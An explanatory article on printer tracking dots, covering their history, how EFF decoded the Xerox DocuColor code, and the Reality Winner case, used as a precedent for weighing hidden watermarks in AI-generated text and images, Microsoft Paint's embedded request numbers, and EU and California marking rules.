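# Printer tracking dots as a precedent for hidden watermarks in AI output

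## What are printer tracking dots, and how did the public learn of them?

Printer tracking dots are tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers and photocopiers add to every page they print in colour. The pattern, also called a machine identification code, encodes the machine's serial number and often the date and time of printing. Manufacturers introduced it in the 1980s to help police trace counterfeit banknotes, and told hardly any customers. A Dutch news report drew wide attention to the practice in 2004. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, worked out how to read one manufacturer's version.

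The dots are a hidden mark, which is a signal in a page, text, image or file that a person does not notice but a suitable tool can read. AI providers now put hidden marks in the text and images their systems produce, and critics cite the dots as a warning of where that may lead. How far the warning applies depends on what the dots record, who can read them and how they got there.

### The dots on the page

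The dots are 0.1 millimetre in size, according to *Secret code added to most colour prints* (2004), by the European digital rights network EDRi. In 2005, EFF found from test prints that the Xerox DocuColor, a line of machines common in print shops, places the dots on a grid inside a block half an inch by one inch. The block has 120 possible dot positions, a little under 2 millimetres apart. The printer repeats the block over the whole printed side, including blank areas, so a scrap of paper is enough to recover the code. In *Decoding Identifying Printer Information* (2007), EFF's technologist Seth Schoen noted that several copies of the block fit on any rectangle the size of a banknote.

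Yellow is the least visible of a colour printer's four inks on white paper. It absorbs blue light and reflects the rest, so under white light a dot differs from the paper only by a little missing blue, which the eye barely registers. Under pure blue light, the paper reflects the light and the dot absorbs nearly all of it, so the dot looks black. A blue keychain LED and a magnifying glass are enough to see the dots. A flatbed scanner also works if the user keeps only the blue channel of the image.

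Inkjet printers do not add the dots, and colour lasers usually leave them off black-and-white pages. The patterns differ between manufacturers. Hewlett-Packard's dots form a nearly square grid with no gaps, while Canon's look chaotic but repeat. Dell's code is the Xerox code rotated 90 degrees, one reason Schoen suspected that the companies building the imaging parts design the codes, whatever the printer's brand. EDRi reports that a handful of companies make the print engines for most brands, which fits that guess. Researchers in Dresden later found grids of 48, 64, 69 or 98 points, according to Techdirt's *Researchers Reveal Details Of Printer Tracking Dots* (2018).

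### How the DocuColor code works

The public understands the DocuColor pattern best, thanks to EFF's *DocuColor Tracking Dot Decoding Guide*. The grid has 15 columns and 8 rows. A dot stands for 1 and an empty position for 0. The top row and the leftmost column are used only for checking, which leaves 14 columns of seven positions each, or 98 bits. From top to bottom, the seven positions are worth 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the value of a column is the sum of the positions that have a dot.

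About ten of the 14 values are in use. Schoen's breakdown lists four values for the serial number, one each for the year, month, day, hour and minute, and one whose meaning EFF did not know.

The serial number takes up columns 14, 13, 12 and 11, read from right to left, with two decimal digits in each. EFF's example is the serial number 00654321, which splits into 00, 65, 43 and 21:

| Column | Value | Positions with a dot | Dots so far | Extra dot in the top row? |
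| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | 00 | none | 0 | yes |
| 13 | 65 | 64 + 1 | 2 | yes |
| 12 | 43 | 32 + 8 + 2 + 1 | 4 | yes |
| 11 | 21 | 16 + 4 + 1 | 3 | no |

The last column of the table shows the error check. Every column must contain an odd number of dots, so the printer adds one in the top row wherever the count would otherwise be even. It uses the leftmost column in the same way to make the count odd in each row below the top one. If a speck of toner looks like a dot at one of the 98 data positions, one row and one column will have an even number of dots, and the false dot lies where they cross.

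The check guards only against misreading. The DocuColor code has no encryption and no secret key, so outsiders needed only to learn the layout to read the dots.

The payload, meaning the information the mark carries, doesn't include a name. To link a serial number to a person, an investigator needs a record such as a manufacturer's or distributor's list of who bought which machine.

### From the 1980s to the Dutch report

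Xerox, its Japanese joint venture Fuji-Xerox and Canon developed the codes in the 1980s, as colour copiers became good enough to alarm the authorities responsible for preventing banknote counterfeiting. The best first-hand account comes from Peter Crean, a senior research fellow at Xerox, in *Government Uses Color Laser Printer Technology to Track Documents* (2004), a PC World article by Tuohey. Crean said that Xerox had built the first encoding mechanism in house about twenty years earlier, because several countries were uneasy about letting it sell colour copiers there.

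Anzuoni writes in *Tracing Paper*, a history of the dots in the magazine Logic, that Japan's government was the first to require traceable codes, and that the US government let manufacturers know unmarked machines could be hard to sell. Anzuoni cites no document for the Japanese requirement, and central bankers wrote in 1995 that the Japanese manufacturers had acted voluntarily. Crean's vaguer version, in which companies acted first to keep markets open, is safer to rely on.

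The fear of counterfeiting had some basis. In the October 2005 press report *Privacy worries?*, a spokesman for the Secret Service, the US agency that investigates counterfeiting, said that copiers and printers produced 56 percent of counterfeit currency, up from 1 percent ten years earlier. The figure covers all kinds of copiers and printers, so it doesn't measure how well the dots deterred counterfeiting.

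The fact that colour copies carried hidden identifiers was published in December 1999, but it drew little attention, and most accounts say the public learned of the dots in 2004. Weinstein, the moderator of an internet mailing list on privacy, published the 1999 news in a special report, *IDs in Color Copies*. A follow-up a few days later, *"Copier" IDs Coming Soon to Consumer Printers?* (Weinstein, 1999), repeated that Xerox had confirmed that colour copies and prints contained invisible identifiers. A columnist in Route Fifty (2000) also covered the story and added that Xerox reportedly required a court order before decoding a copy, except for some government agencies.

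In October 2004 the Dutch journalist Wilbert de Vries reported in the online magazine Webwereld that police were using the marks to trace printers, reportedly in a case of forged railway tickets. This time a named police spokesman confirmed it. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the minister of economic affairs for a list of the manufacturers involved and an explanation of the secrecy. According to EDRi's *EFF research into hidden codes colour prints* (2005), the minister agreed that manufacturers should tell their customers but did not require them to. Canon received a German "Big Brother Award" for the practice in 2004.

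Tuohey's article followed on 22 November. In it, Crean compared the dots to a licence plate. Readers also learned that they could see the dots with a blue LED and a magnifying glass, so anyone with access to a colour laser printer could now check the story at home. That probably did more than the police statement to keep people interested in it.

### How EFF read the code

In *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*, Schoen told Tom's Hardware that EFF took up the question because of Tuohey's article. EFF staff printed eight specially designed test sheets at copy shops in San Francisco and examined them under a toy microscope. They copied the dots from a DocuColor 12 into a text file, turned each column into a number and published the 15 numbers in a preliminary paper. They did not yet know what the numbers meant, and they warned that encryption might make the effort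 fail.

The team needed printouts to compare, so EFF asked the public to print the same sheets and send them in with a configuration page or other details of the machine. Several hundred sets arrived from about 100 models. Two volunteers, Patrick Murphy and Joel Alwen, typed dot patterns into text files so that the team could compare them without going back to the paper. The team also printed one page repeatedly on a single machine. Schoen noticed that the numbers in the right-hand part of the grid stayed the same while others increased, which suggested that the fixed numbers were a serial number and the increasing ones recorded the time.

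After collecting the printouts, the team took about a week to decode the dots. Schoen estimated that the investigation cost under $1,000. The team had expected to find a serial number and perhaps a model number, but was surprised to find the time of printing, accurate to the minute. EFF announced the result on 17 October 2005 in *Secret Code in Color Printers Lets Government Track You* and put a free decoding program on its website. Xerox had previously indicated that only the Secret Service could read the code.

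EFF published the pattern in the preliminary paper before anyone there knew how to read it, though decoding it takes only a few steps. With the parity bits removed, and reading from right to left, columns 14 to 11 hold 21, 5, 28 and 57, which makes the serial number 21052857. Column 10 has a dot in all seven positions, too high a value for any part of a date or time. The columns further left, skipping three empty ones, hold 5, 6, 21, 12 and 50, which gives 12:50 on 21 June 2005.

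The successful decoding covered only one family of codes. By August 2007 volunteers had partly broken the code that Epson and Konica Minolta used, but EFF understood only the structure of Hewlett-Packard's code. Schoen pointed out that tracing a document does not always require decoding its dots. Many printers that leave out the date and time print the same pattern on every page, so an investigator with access to a suspect printer can print a new page and compare its pattern with the document's.

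### What governments and manufacturers agreed

EFF could not learn from the dots who had wanted them, so it sent freedom-of-information requests to ten US federal agencies. According to Schoen, the Secret Service was about two years past its legal deadline in August 2007. The Bureau of Engraving and Printing (2008), which prints US banknotes, released 650 pages in December 2008. It withheld the names of meeting attendees, saying that disclosure would invade their privacy.

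The most informative papers come from Special Study Group 2 (SSG-2), which the central banks of the Group of Ten countries set up in January 1993 to combat counterfeiting on colour copiers. In July 1995 its chairman sent a progress report to Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve (Armand, 1995). Most of the report concerns ways to make a copier recognise a banknote and refuse to copy it. Armand also mentioned a system that police could use to trace a counterfeit to the specific copier that made it, and said it was already in operation. According to the attached summary, the Japan Business Machine Makers Association (JBMA), whose members then made all the world's colour copiers, had developed this system "voluntarily".

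By 1998 tracing was a routine service. Robert Stone (1998), in *Agenda/Summary for Plenary Meeting*, called it a success with police forces in several parts of the world. The JBMA supplied them with analysis software called BITMAP, and manufacturers identified individual copiers at no extra charge. BITMAP apparently revealed only the manufacturer, so the police then had to ask that company about the machine. Some 23 countries received the software, according to *Tracking dots in printers* (2016), a history based on the released papers. According to minutes that the Bank for International Settlements (1998) circulated after a meeting in Stockholm, the JBMA had so far paid for everything but now asked for 500,000 yen towards an upgrade. The minutes also reminded delegates to report trouble in getting information from any manufacturer.

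Stone's summary mentions a signed memorandum with the JBMA covering the banknote detectors in new copiers, but no equivalent for tracing. The papers thus document a standing arrangement between police, central banks and manufacturers, but don't show who first asked for it or on what terms. The July 1995 minutes of a US government committee, Ferguson's *Advanced Counterfeit Deterrence Steering Committee Final Minutes* (1995), cast some doubt on the word "voluntarily". They list a "finger print" as one of two systems whose development SSG-2 had approved. If that means the tracing system, the central banks were more involved in it than Armand's summary suggests.

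No US law required the dots, though SSG-2 proposed that each country look into legislation on anti-counterfeiting features in copiers, and the Treasury's lawyers were to review the idea. *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014) found no law or regulation that required manufacturers to track users or prevented them from ending the practice or offering an opt-out. No law limited the government's use of the dots to counterfeiting cases either, as EFF complained in 2005.

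Governments could press for tracing without a statute. The Associated Press obtained a 1998 US government invitation for companies to bid for work, which stated that "any color printer must include a tracing system". A blog post, *At CNN, "U.S. offers download of new $50 bill"* (2004), quotes the passage. Xerox's German documentation for one DocuColor model attributes its marking system to the demands of "numerous governments". When EFF announced the decoding of the dots, it reported that the Secret Service had admitted to a deal with selected manufacturers.

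EFF has also made the larger claim that a secret agreement bound all the major manufacturers, but with varying confidence. In a 2015 note on its list of printers, EFF wrote that the released papers "suggested" such an agreement and that it still did not know whether this was correct. Two years later, commenting on the arrest of Reality Winner, an intelligence contractor accused of leaking a document, EFF stated without qualification that the dots resulted from secret agreements between governments and the industry, which the papers support less well than the cautious 2015 wording.

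The 2017 comment also describes a later generation of codes. EFF wrote that, according to some of the documents it had obtained, newer printers apparently mark a page by slightly rearranging dots they were going to print anyway, so a blue lamp would reveal no extra dots. EFF named no model that works this way, but it advises owners to assume that any recent colour laser printer marks its pages, even one with a "no" in EFF's list, which means only that nobody saw yellow dots.

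Yellow-dot codes have probably changed too. Anzuoni tried the Dresden researchers' decoding software on a page from a Xerox DocuColor and got no result, even though the dots were visible under an ultraviolet lamp. The printer may have used a revised code or one that the researchers had never catalogued.

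## Whom did the dots expose, and did they identify Reality Winner?

Tracking dots lead an investigator to a machine. To identify a person, the investigator also needs a record linking the machine to that person, such as a sales list or a print log, and a record-keeper willing to hand it over. Some of these records are much more precise than others.

### From the machine to its user

Sellers often keep records that link a printer's serial number to its buyer, though they keep them for other reasons. OUT-LAW (2005), a British legal news service, asked the online computer retailer dabs.com about the dots. Its spokesperson, Louise Derbyshire, had not known that printers marked their pages. But the company used serial numbers to track its stock through the warehouse and out to customers, so if required, Derbyshire said, "we could trace the delivery address." That address may not identify who printed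 a document, because many people share the printer in an office or copy shop, and a retailer has no record of who bought a machine second-hand.

The Dutch railway police had less precise sales records to work with in 2004. John (2005), in *Police can now trace printed materials*, reposted most of Wilbert de Vries's article about their forged-ticket inquiry. The dot code on the tickets led two officers to a large Dutch distributor. Its director said that they already knew exactly which printer they were after and wanted to know who had bought it. The company could trace the printer only to a batch of about a hundred, and the officers left with the sales information for all of them. The inquiry was still running when de Vries wrote.

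That case is also less firmly sourced than the method. EDRi reported that the police spokesman who confirmed the method said it had worked before but gave no details. De Vries learned of the railway inquiry from anonymous sources.

A company can also refuse to help. In 1971, before the dots existed, activists burgled a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent newspapers copies of files that exposed COINTELPRO, the FBI's programme for sabotaging left-wing groups. Anzuoni recounts that Xerox helped the FBI identify the copier model as a Xerox 660 and gave it a list of customers who leased that model. Then Xerox decided "at the very highest level" to stop cooperating. The FBI put more than 200 agents on the case but never prosecuted anyone. Anzuoni blames Xerox's refusal, though a list of everyone who leased a 660 might not have led to the burglars. A serial number on every copy would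 have narrowed that list to one customer.

An employer's print log can be far more exact than a sales list, because it can record who sent each job and when. Reality Winner printed her document at work, where her employer kept such records.

### How the FBI says it found Winner

Winner was a contractor at a National Security Agency (NSA) facility in Georgia. The main public account of the investigation comes from two affidavits by Justin Garrick, an FBI agent. According to *Application for a Search Warrant* (Garrick, 2017), Winner searched the agency's classified system on 9 May 2017 and printed a top-secret report issued four days earlier. The report, on Russian hacking around the 2016 US election, was unrelated to her job and was the only intelligence report she printed that month. A few days later she mailed it to The Intercept, a news site.

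On 24 May a reporter for The Intercept texted photographs of the pages to a government contractor he knew and asked whether they were genuine. The reporter mentioned that the envelope was postmarked Augusta, Georgia, where Winner lived. The contractor thought the document was a fake, but on 1 June told the NSA about the exchange. The Intercept had already approached the NSA directly on 30 May and given it a copy. NSA staff noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. The NSA notified the FBI on 1 June.

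In Garrick's account, the NSA identified Winner in two steps. It first audited access to the report and found that six people had printed it. It then checked those six people's desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with The Intercept. In late March she had written from a personal Gmail account, apparently to ask for transcripts of a podcast, and The Intercept had confirmed a subscription. These emails were more than a month older than the report, so on their own they were weak evidence that she had leaked it, but they mattered because the audit had already narrowed the list to six people.

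Garrick writes in *Criminal Complaint* (2017) that Winner admitted printing, removing and mailing the report when he spoke to her at home on 3 June. The Intercept published its story, with scans of the pages, on 5 June. The Justice Department announced Winner's arrest shortly afterwards, as The Intercept's *Statement on Justice Department Allegations* (2017) recounts.

The published scans cannot have led the FBI to Winner, because she had confessed two days before they appeared. If the dots helped, investigators must have found them on the copy that The Intercept gave the NSA on 30 May, or possibly in the photographs that the reporter texted to the contractor.

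### What the published scans gave away

Readers found the dots within hours. Ted Han, a developer at the document-hosting service DocumentCloud, was among the first to post about them, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Tech sleuths cracked the mysterious code that turns your printer into a spying tool* (2017). The best-known demonstration is Errata Security's *How Intercept Outed Reality Winner* (2017), a blog post by the security researcher Rob Graham. Graham zoomed in on a white part of the page, took a screenshot and inverted the colours to bring out the dots. He then turned the image upside down and entered the pattern in EFF's online decoder.

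The decoder returned model number 54, serial number 29535218, and a printing time of 6:20 on 9 May 2017. Garrick gives the same date for Winner's printing. Graham argued that the NSA logs every print job, so it could match the printer and the minute to a person. That is plausible, and if the log was complete, the dots would probably have led to one user without any search of email accounts.

Many people concluded that the dots had helped identify Winner. Techdirt (2017) made the claim in its headline, *How Document-Tracking Dots Helped The FBI Track Down Russian Hacking Doc Leaker*. Fortune (2018) wrote that the dots "no doubt clinched the case", just after conceding that the FBI had not mentioned them in its court filings. TU Dresden (2018), the university whose researchers catalogued the dot patterns, stated that Winner had reportedly been "identified and convicted based on the yellow dots".

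EFF was more careful, although the case would have strikingly confirmed its warnings. It pointed out that the arrest affidavit, which described how the government had found its suspect, did not mention the dots, and that they had quite possibly played no role. Garrick does not mention them in the search-warrant affidavit either. In *Which Was a More Sensitive Open Secret*, a post on a national security blog, emptywheel likewise found nothing about them in the official record but had no doubt that the FBI or NSA had used them to confirm the identification. Fortune (2017), a year before its bolder article, called the traces on Winner's work computer "a far bigger giveaway than the dots".

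The lack of any mention does not prove that investigators ignored the dots. Garrick wrote in both affidavits that he was including only enough to show probable cause, not everything he knew. Stand With Reality's list of filings in the case, *Original Court Documents*, includes dozens that are classified or restricted. In December 2017 the court allowed the government to withhold some evidence from the defence. Winner pleaded guilty in 2018, so no trial tested the FBI's account, which The Intercept had urged readers to treat with scepticism.

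The dots could have identified the printer and, with the NSA's log, probably the user. No public record shows that investigators used the dots or needed to. The NSA had a copy of the document and a record of everyone who had printed it. If Winner had used a black-and-white printer, the audit would still have produced the same six names. The case is much better evidence of the risk of exposure from an employer's logs than from yellow dots.

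### The Pokémon cards

The dots were clearer evidence in a dispute over trading cards. Collectors had bought hundreds of cards sold as Pokémon prototypes, which the game's designers had supposedly used for testing in 1995 and 1996. The grading company CGC had certified them as authentic. In January 2025, a member of a collectors' forum reported finding tracking dots on them in a thread titled *Many of the Pokemon playtest cards were likely printed in 2024*.

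Cardlines, a card-collecting site, explains how to read the date. The cards carried the DocuColor pattern. The bits in the year column were 011000, which is 16 + 8, or 24, and the full date was 29 June 2024. A printer's clock can be wrong, but someone in 1996 would have had no obvious reason to set one 28 years ahead.

CGC announced a full investigation, according to cllct's *CGC investigating possibly forged Pokémon prototype cards*, and later asked owners to return the cards. Kotaku reported that it was still unclear how many were fake.

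The collectors needed no lookup record because they were not trying to find a person. The date was enough to discredit a card, and they could read it without help from Xerox or the police. But the absence of dots does not prove that a card is authentic. Another collector in the same thread found no dots on a different card and concluded only that it had probably come from a different printer, which left its age unknown.

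### The arguments for and against

Defenders of the dots first point to counterfeiting. A good colour copier lets someone who can't engrave produce a passable banknote, and the note itself gives the police few clues. The serial number encoded in the dots gives them a machine to look for. Canon's spokeswoman Anna McIntyre told de Vries that anti-counterfeiting features were good for customers too, since a business could be confident that its machines would produce only legal documents.

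Lorelei Pagano, a counterfeiting specialist at the US Secret Service, told Tuohey that the government used the serial numbers only to investigate counterfeiting. If that is right, someone who prints a newsletter or a party invitation has nothing to fear, because nobody will look up the number.

EFF's main objection concerned anonymous publishing. In its *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*, the attorney Lee Tien argued that underground democracy movements will always need "the anonymity of simple paper documents", as did the makers of samizdat, the banned writings passed by hand in the Soviet Union. The dots make it easier for a government to find the people who make such documents. FindLaw's *Printers and Privacy*, a 2005 legal commentary, made a related point by calling laser printers the modern form of the printing press.

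EFF also objected that printer owners, most of whom knew nothing about the dots, had never consented to them. Only the Secret Service's assurance limited the dots to counterfeiting cases. According to Snopes, a fact-checking site, Seth Schoen told USA Today that nothing about the technology itself imposes that limit.

Schoen's point has the best support. The Dutch police were already using the codes against forged railway tickets. A promise from a US agency could not bind foreign police, an employer with a print log, or the private citizens who could read the dots once EFF had put its decoder online. Yet in 2008 USA Today quoted Pagano as saying that the Secret Service was the only US body able to decode the information.

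The argument about dissidents is harder to assess. Tien warned about what the dots made possible but named nobody they had exposed. Winner later became the standard example, but the evidence in her case doesn't settle whether the dots identified her. There is also little public evidence of the benefits, partly because the police have said so little about their successes. Outsiders can't tell how many counterfeiters the dots have caught or how much the dots have harmed other people.

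### The European Commission's reply

The privacy objection reached the European Commission in November 2007, when Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, submitted a written question. OUT-LAW's *Commissioner says printers could break human rights law* reports that Hassi asked whether manufacturers' practices, including what they told consumers, complied with European data protection and consumer law.

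Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied on 23 January 2008 that the Commission knew of no national or European law specifically on tracking in colour printers and copiers (Frattini, 2008, *Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*). He wrote that information from a traced page did not necessarily relate to an identifiable person. Where it did, processing it "may give rise to the violation of fundamental human rights", namely privacy, and might also violate the right to protection of personal data. He added that the 1995 Data Protection Directive applied whatever the technology.

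Frattini's answer therefore depends on whether there is a record for looking up the serial number. The number alone identifies a machine, but it becomes information about a person once someone can match it to a buyer or a print job. Frattini did not say whether any manufacturer or police force had broken the law, and he did not answer the question about telling consumers. Some later accounts overstate the reply's authority. TU Dresden, for example, presents the remark about personal data as a conclusion of the European Parliament, but it came from one commissioner's written answer to one member.

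No European rule specific to printer codes appears to have followed. The General Data Protection Regulation replaced the directive in 2018, but it covers personal data in general and has no provision on printers.

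## Do hidden AI marks identify the user, as the dots identify the printer?

Europe has a specific rule for marking AI output, though it has none for printer codes. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark the text, images, audio and video their systems generate so that software can recognise them. The mark only has to show that AI made or altered the content. Anthropic says its text mark shows only that. Microsoft Paint hides a different number in its AI pictures for each request, and that number could be used to identify the user if Microsoft records who made each request.

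### How a text watermark works

A watermark is a hidden mark in the content itself, in its word choices or pixels, so copying the content also copies the mark. Claude, Anthropic's language model, generates text one word at a time, normally using a random number to choose from a list of plausible next words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" would do. With the watermark on, the randomness comes from a secret key combined with the previous few words. The text reads normally, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices fit the key.

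Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in Nature in 2024. The method resembles a knockout tournament. In a simplified one-round version, the model draws two candidate words according to their probabilities. A formula uses the key, the preceding words and the candidate itself to score each candidate 0 or 1, and the scores look random to anyone without the key. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random. The published method runs many rounds, each with its own scores. Because the candidates come from the model's own list, the watermark doesn't push it towards odd words.

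The detector, the tool that tests for the mark, recalculates the scores from the text and the key. About half the words in unmarked text should score 1. Marked text has more 1s, but only where the model had a real choice. If both draws produce the same word, it is equally likely to score 0 or 1. If they produce different words, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, since it scores 0 only when both candidates do. So if the draws differ 40% of the time, the share of 1s is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 60%.

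Detection depends on the length of the text, as an invented example shows. Suppose a detector finds 120 words with a score of 1 in a text of 200. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 7.1. The result is 20 ÷ 7.1 = 2.8 standard deviations above chance (z = 2.8), and two or three unmarked texts in a thousand would score at least as high. In a text of 800 words with the same 60% share, the count is 480 against an expected 400, the standard deviation is 14.1 and z = 5.7. The chance of a false match falls to about eight in a billion.

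A watermark is harder to detect in text that leaves the model few choices of words, however long the text is. Anthropic points out that only one word can complete the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, and that much computer code has to be exact. When Claude only corrects someone's grammar, the watermark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them to detect it. A translation by Claude carries the watermark throughout, because Claude chooses every word.

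### A separate key for each user

A provider that wanted to trace its users could give each of them a separate key and test a suspect text against all the keys. With a billion users, even 480 matches out of 800 would only narrow the search to several users, because about eight wrong keys would match that well by chance.

A somewhat longer text would solve the problem. In the same invented example, 750 out of 1,250 gives z = 7.1, and the chance that even one of a billion wrong keys matches falls below one in a thousand. Real text is less regular than the example, and testing a billion keys takes more computing than testing one, but the statistics wouldn't prevent a provider from tracing a long document to one user.

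Anthropic says nothing in its watermark or the watermark's key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a chat. Outsiders can't easily check that without the key, but printer buyers in the 1990s never had such a specific public statement about what the hidden marks contained.

### How much an image can carry

An image can hold a larger payload than a paragraph. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the watermark Google puts on its AI-generated images and tests a version for outside partners. That version fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image, compared with 98 data bits in the DocuColor grid. Thirty bits can give each of a billion users a different number, so both have ample room for a user identifier.

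The size of a payload doesn't show what it contains. Gowal and colleagues write that their payload can serve different AI models, users and deployment scenarios, and that it has to distinguish between customers when several companies share the system. They don't say what the mark on Google's own images contains. Their design also separates detecting the watermark from reading its payload, so a public detector can report that an image is marked without revealing the payload.

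The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI, which also puts SynthID watermarks in its images and audio. OpenAI says its public checking tool does not identify who created the content, but that does not establish what the watermark's payload contains.

Image files can also carry provenance metadata, a signed record of what made or edited the file. The common standard is C2PA, and its records are called Content Credentials. Claude's record contains only the fact that Claude made or processed the file, but other records contain more. Microsoft says that metadata on images, audio and video from its Microsoft 365 programs might include the AI model, the app and the time of creation, even if the user has turned off visible watermarks. C2PA is open, so anyone with a suitable tool can read the record.

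### The number in Microsoft Paint

The closest known match to the printer dots came to light in August 2026, when the developer Xusheng Li reverse-engineered Paint, the image editor that comes with Windows. Some recent PCs can generate Paint's AI pictures locally, but Paint still sends the user's prompt to Microsoft for moderation, as Li (2026) explains in *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*. Microsoft's server returns an edited prompt and a GUID, a 128-bit number meant to be unique. Once the PC has generated the picture, Paint hides the GUID in its pixels.

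Paint adds a fixed byte before the GUID and a checksum after it, for a total of 144 bits, and places each bit in the image at least three times. Users can turn off the visible Copilot logo, but this doesn't affect the hidden number. If Paint can't add the number, it returns an error instead of the picture. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that Microsoft's Photos app uses the same mechanism but delivers the picture even when it can't add the number.

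According to CyberInsider, the GUID appears to belong to a single request, not permanently to a device or user. In one respect, this protects users better than the dots do. Anyone who can read the dots can connect two pages from the same DocuColor by their shared serial number, but Paint pictures from separate requests have different GUIDs, even if the same person made them.

Microsoft may be able to connect them, however. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* tells users that they must sign in with a Microsoft account and that the company collects device and user identifiers, along with their prompts, to prevent abuse. A 2024 Microsoft help page said the same about pictures generated on the user's own PC. If Microsoft stores the GUID with those identifiers, it can trace a picture to an account. This would usually identify a person more precisely than a printer sales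 list, because people tend to have their own accounts.

Nobody has shown that Microsoft stores the watermarks together with user IDs. The title of a forum post by nicolaasjan, *Microsoft AI watermarks in Paint and Photos are linked to user IDs*, overstates the news report the post reproduces, which says only that Microsoft could "in theory" identify users if it associates each prompt with its sender. Tom's Hardware's coverage includes no comment from Microsoft, and it is still unknown how long the company keeps the relevant records.

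The number could plausibly be there to help recover the picture's provenance information if someone removes the metadata, rather than to trace people. Li found the same GUID in the picture's C2PA record, and Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* describes linking a watermark to a C2PA record for this purpose. Such a link requires a number specific to the record, but no connection to an account.

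| Mark | Size of payload | What it identifies | Record that could lead to a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DocuColor dots | 98 data bits | A machine, with the date and time | Sales list or print log |
| Claude's text watermark | No separate payload | Claude | Stored chats, if they include the passage |
| SynthID-Image, partner version | 136 bits | Whatever the operator chooses | Depends on the operator's choice |
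| Paint's hidden number | 128 bits, plus 16 for format and checking | One request | Microsoft's request records, if they include the GUID |

### What the law requires

European law does not require a number like Paint's. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code on 10 June to help companies comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations have signed it. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, signatories must in most cases combine at least two methods: signed and time-stamped metadata where the format allows it, and an invisible watermark. Plain text can't hold metadata, and text under 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) doesn't need a watermark. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026 and existing ones by 2 December.

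The code also offers two optional methods that could affect anonymity more than the watermark does. With fingerprinting, the provider stores a condensed description of each output to recognise it later, even after edits. With logging, the provider records each time the system generates something. The code says that providers must do this in a "privacy-preserving manner", but Wilson Sonsini notes that it doesn't explain in detail how. A log that includes account names could identify users even if the watermark doesn't.

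California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires more in the mark itself. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the hidden disclosure must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and "a unique identifier", either directly or through a link to a website.

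The DocuColor dots record nearly the same information, apart from the provider and system names. But the California identifier doesn't have to refer to a person or a device, and a number for each image would seem to be enough. The Act also requires providers to offer a free detector that does not reveal "personal provenance data", which includes unique device or service information that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. This restriction protects users from members of the public who check an image, but not from a provider that can read the whole payload.

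### Who can read the marks

Anthropic decides who may test text for Claude's watermark. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview open to eligible regulators, law enforcement bodies, news organisations, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and EU civil society groups. Some businesses that need to check their own Claude output also have access. Anyone can check a file's Content Credentials with a free tool, and OpenAI's checker for images and audio is also public.

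EFF has pointed out that people can use a public detector to remove a watermark, by editing the text until the detector no longer finds it, and that if the company keeps the detector to itself, people have to send the company every text they want to check, including private messages. Under the European code, detectors must not retain what people submit. This reduces the privacy risk, but the company still receives the text.

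If the police run a leaked memo through Claude's detector and get a match, they learn that Claude probably wrote or edited some of it and which company to ask for records, but they don't get a name. Police using the BITMAP software for colour copies apparently also learned which company to ask, but not a name.

If a court orders the provider to search its chats, and it still has the one in which the passage appeared, that chat may lead to an account. This can work even if the watermark contains no user identifier, just as the NSA could list the six people who had printed Reality Winner's document without using the dots. Investigators could also search the logs for unmarked text, but they would first have to guess which provider to ask.

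Images can be traced in the same way. Gowal and colleagues explored storing a compact description of each generated image in an internal database and searching it for matches. They note that storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so a provider would need to limit how long it keeps entries. The provider could then trace an image to a user only while it kept the image's entry and a link from it to an account.

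### Could a label become an identifier?

In 2023, the digital rights group Access Now objected in *Watermarking & generative AI* to marks that identify whoever wrote the prompt, because they could help authorities identify dissidents or expose whistleblowers. The group considered marks that identify only the AI model "somewhat less dangerous".

Some people who object to SynthID online doubt that marks will stay that limited, citing the printer dots. The technology can already hide more than a hundred bits in a picture, and the law is making hidden marks routine. A provider could later replace a bare label with an account number, and users would see no difference. This might not require a new law, since the printer codes required none in the US.

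The history of the dots supports only part of this argument. Their use expanded from banknotes to railway tickets, but there is no sign that they started as a bare label and later became an identifier. Paint is better evidence that a label can carry more information than it needs to, because its number goes beyond what Article 50 requires. But that number identifies a request, and no one has shown that Microsoft uses it to find people.

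Defenders of AI marks can reply that the providers have announced them and that the marks identify a system, not a person. Printer manufacturers, by contrast, "quietly" added serial numbers, according to MIT Technology Review's *Your Color Laser Printer May be Spying On You!* (2004). Google announced its image watermark in August 2023, and Anthropic published an explanation of its text mark in August 2026. Customers and regulators can hold the companies to these public statements.

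How useful the reply is depends on what the company has disclosed. Anthropic has explained both that the mark exists and what information it carries. Microsoft's help page on Image Creator for Paint users mentions the C2PA record but not the number in the pixels. An outsider had to find that number, much as EFF had to decode the dots.

Even a label that shows only that AI was used can harm people who wrote most of a text themselves. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could carry an AI mark if they use Claude to tidy up or translate them. Access Now gave the example of a dyslexic person who uses ChatGPT to make their writing clearer and then faces discrimination because of the label. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words for the watermark to be detected, but Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark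 can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

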